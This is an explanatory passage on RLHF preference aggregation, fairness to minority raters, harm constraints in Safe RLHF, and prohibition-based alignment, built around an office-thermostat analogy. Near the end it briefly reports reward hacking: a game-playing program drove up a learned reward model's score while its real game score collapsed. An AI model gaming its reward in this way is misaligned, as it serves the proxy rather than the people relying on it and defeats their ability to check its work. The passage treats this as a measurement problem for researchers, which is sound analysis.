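Another training method, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches this limit. It searches for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote. The worst case for RLHF is at least about twice as bad when *β* is large, and it can grow exponentially with *β* once developers restrict how far the model may move from its original behaviour. Typical losses may be much smaller than these worst cases. These bounds also concern the average, which can be high while a minority does badly.

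In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated three groups of raters, who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers, and measured results for each group separately. A pooled reward model agreed with the best-served group 56.2% of the time and with the other two 41.2% and 40.3% of the time. Training a separate model for each cluster of similar preferences improved agreement for all three groups and narrowed the gap between best and worst from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. This is weak evidence about majorities, because the best-served group, which the paper calls the majority, had 20 raters, the same number as each of the others. The pooled model's overall accuracy was also only 46.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

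A developer can instead train the language model to raise the score of whichever group is worst off, as MaxMin-RLHF (2024) does. This resembles minimising the worst distance in the office, but it needs a reliable reward model for the worst-off group, and a small group provides few comparisons to train one. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that, on a task using film reviews, the minority's score under MaxMin-RLHF fell by 12.3% when the minority shrank from 20% of the data to 1%. The score fell by 5.5% under a method that learns features common to all the groups, and at 1% it was 16.5% higher than under MaxMin-RLHF.

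Better rules for combining raters' choices can't recover what raters had no way to express. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that a choice between two answers doesn't record how strong the preference is or the reason for it. The format also doesn't let raters separate what they personally like from what they think is good for the public. Comfort surveys partly avoid these limits by asking follow-up questions.

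### Constraints on what a model may do

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) argue in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that blocking an action can work better than giving it a large negative reward, because larger rewards later could outweigh the penalty. Prediction errors make this worse, for example if the system wrongly predicts a large reward. Their main caveat is that people then have to know which actions can lead to unacceptable outcomes. This is manageable for a thermostat with a lower limit of 18 °C but much harder for a model that can write anything. Leike and colleagues suggest that other AI systems may have to help.

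*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trains a language model under a constraint on harm. Raters check each answer against 14 categories of harm, then rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model learns from the harmlessness data to give harmful answers a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost. During training, a Lagrange multiplier sets the weight of cost against reward.

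Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. Because this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they limited the average cost instead, with an adjustable margin. As in a building, the average can meet the limit even when some individual cases do not. If nine answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of +5, the average is −0.4, so without a margin the model meets the constraint although one answer in ten is harmful.

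Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers to the researchers' test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators also found the answers more helpful. The constraint may explain only part of this improvement, because each round used new ratings and the later rounds added prompts written to provoke harmful answers. For a more direct comparison, Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and weights of 5 or more improved one goal at the other's expense. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but fell short of the multiplier, as judged by GPT-4. A more carefully tuned weight might have come closer, since seven values make for a coarse search.

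*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a later method that tightens the constraint by replacing the average with a high-confidence guarantee. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) combines fixed weights for soft goals with multipliers for hard ones in the same formula, much like the mixture of requirements proposed for the ten-person office.

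Lin and Brown try to learn a safety limit without asking raters about safety separately. They assume that each person's reward combines personal tastes with a shared penalty for anything unsafe. If the penalty is large enough, everyone prefers every safe behaviour to every unsafe one, and a reward model trained on their pooled preferences learns to score safe behaviours higher. But adding this model's reward to a new task's reward can work badly, because the model also learns the majority's personal tastes. They instead learn a set of behaviours that match different raters' preferences, and let the controller choose only among those.

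In six simulated control tasks, this cut safety violations to 2 or 3% of the number committed by a controller trained on the task alone. In a small language test with an 80/20 split between two simulated raters, the score for harmful choices fell from 0.24 to zero, but the task score also fell from 0.95 to 0.75.

The simulated raters agreed about safety because the researchers had programmed them to, and Lin and Brown acknowledge that real crowds may not. Even when people agree on limits, that might do little to resolve their disagreements. In the ten-person office, everyone prefers 21.5 °C to anything colder and 26 °C to anything warmer, so their votes would reveal those two limits, but all their disagreements are about the temperatures in between.

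### Are prohibitions easier to specify than preferences?

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that developers should concentrate on learning what people reject. Which answer is better depends on who is asking, what they already know and many other interacting factors, so no list of examples can cover every case. Cheng thinks someone can check whether an answer breaks a prohibition, such as one against revealing private information, without knowing anybody's full preferences. Each new prohibition also rules out more bad answers while the earlier ones stay excluded, so with enough prohibitions nearly every remaining answer should be acceptable.

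The paper has no new experiments but cites several others. In one, a model trained only by penalising wrong reasoning matched a model trained with standard reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. However, mathematics problems have correct answers that don't depend on who marks them.

Thermal comfort is a harder test because people disagree about where "too cold" begins, although "nobody should be too cold" sounds like a prohibition. Even ASHRAE has changed which votes it counts as satisfied. A limit can therefore be hard to set, even if it is easy to check afterward.

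Raters disagree about harm as well. In Dai and colleagues' data, they agreed with one another less often on safety (66.53%) than on helpfulness (69.00%), the opposite of what Cheng's argument would suggest. Separating the two questions did help, as agreement was only 61.65% when raters gave one overall judgement. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The supposedly fixed limit therefore depends partly on whose ratings the developer keeps.

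Prohibitions can also rule out every option, as they would in the ten-person office if nobody were allowed to be too cold or too warm. A language model can avoid this by refusing to answer, but a refusal could hurt someone with an urgent medical question. Prohibitions also don't help much in choosing among the answers that remain. The reward model trained only on harmlessness picked the more helpful answer 49.5% of the time, which is about chance.

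Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone need positive preferences, and would use prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency. This division makes sense where a test doesn't depend on taste, as with a false citation or a room at 16 °C. When people disagree about whether something is harmful, a developer who prohibits it is still choosing some people's preferences over others'.

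### Where the comparison with a room fails

Unlike a room, which has one temperature at a time, a language model can give each person a different answer. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an example with two equally common types of user, each of whom gets a benefit of 1 from their preferred answer and 0 from the other. Any single policy for everybody gives an average benefit of 0.5, while a policy that depends on the user's type gives 1. In an office, the equivalent of the second policy would be giving everyone their own room.

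They also used real people's ratings of four coffees to test a method that learns one policy for many overlapping groups, though they simulated the comparisons used for training. For the worst-served group, the best single coffee was on average 1.28 times as good as what Nash learning provided and 1.08 times as good as what the new method provided.

Tailoring therefore removes much of the conflict that makes the office difficult, and a developer who can do it has less reason to look for a fair compromise. It works only if the model has information that helps predict what people want. Brodkey and colleagues prove that without such information, the worst case is no better than with a single policy. Collecting it raises the same privacy concerns as personal comfort models. Some rules also have to be the same for everyone, such as whether the model will help with a weapon.

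Comfort also has a physical model. PMV predicts votes poorly, but it is based on measurable heat losses, and a thermometer can show that a room is at 16 °C whatever reward the controller receives. A reward model for answers usually has no comparable check. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a program learned to play a video game using a fixed reward model. The reward model's score kept rising while the program's real score in the game collapsed. The researchers could detect this from the game score, but for advice or an essay they would have to ask people again.

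The largest difference is that occupants vote on a temperature they feel themselves, whereas a language model's answer can harm somebody who never uses the model, such as the target of a harassment campaign it helps to plan. Raters can only judge such harms on other people's behalf. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who provide evidence from raters who have authority to decide, like a "mini-legislature". An occupant who votes "warmer" has some authority over their own comfort. A rater who judges a threat against a stranger is better seen as giving evidence, and adding more raters wouldn't give the stranger a say.

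*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should follow standards suited to their role, such as assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on those standards. For a widely used model, this could include millions of people whom no developer has ever surveyed, which is one reason to doubt that any rule for combining ratings is enough. An office has far fewer unsurveyed people with a stake, mainly visitors and cleaners, and its designer can ask them.
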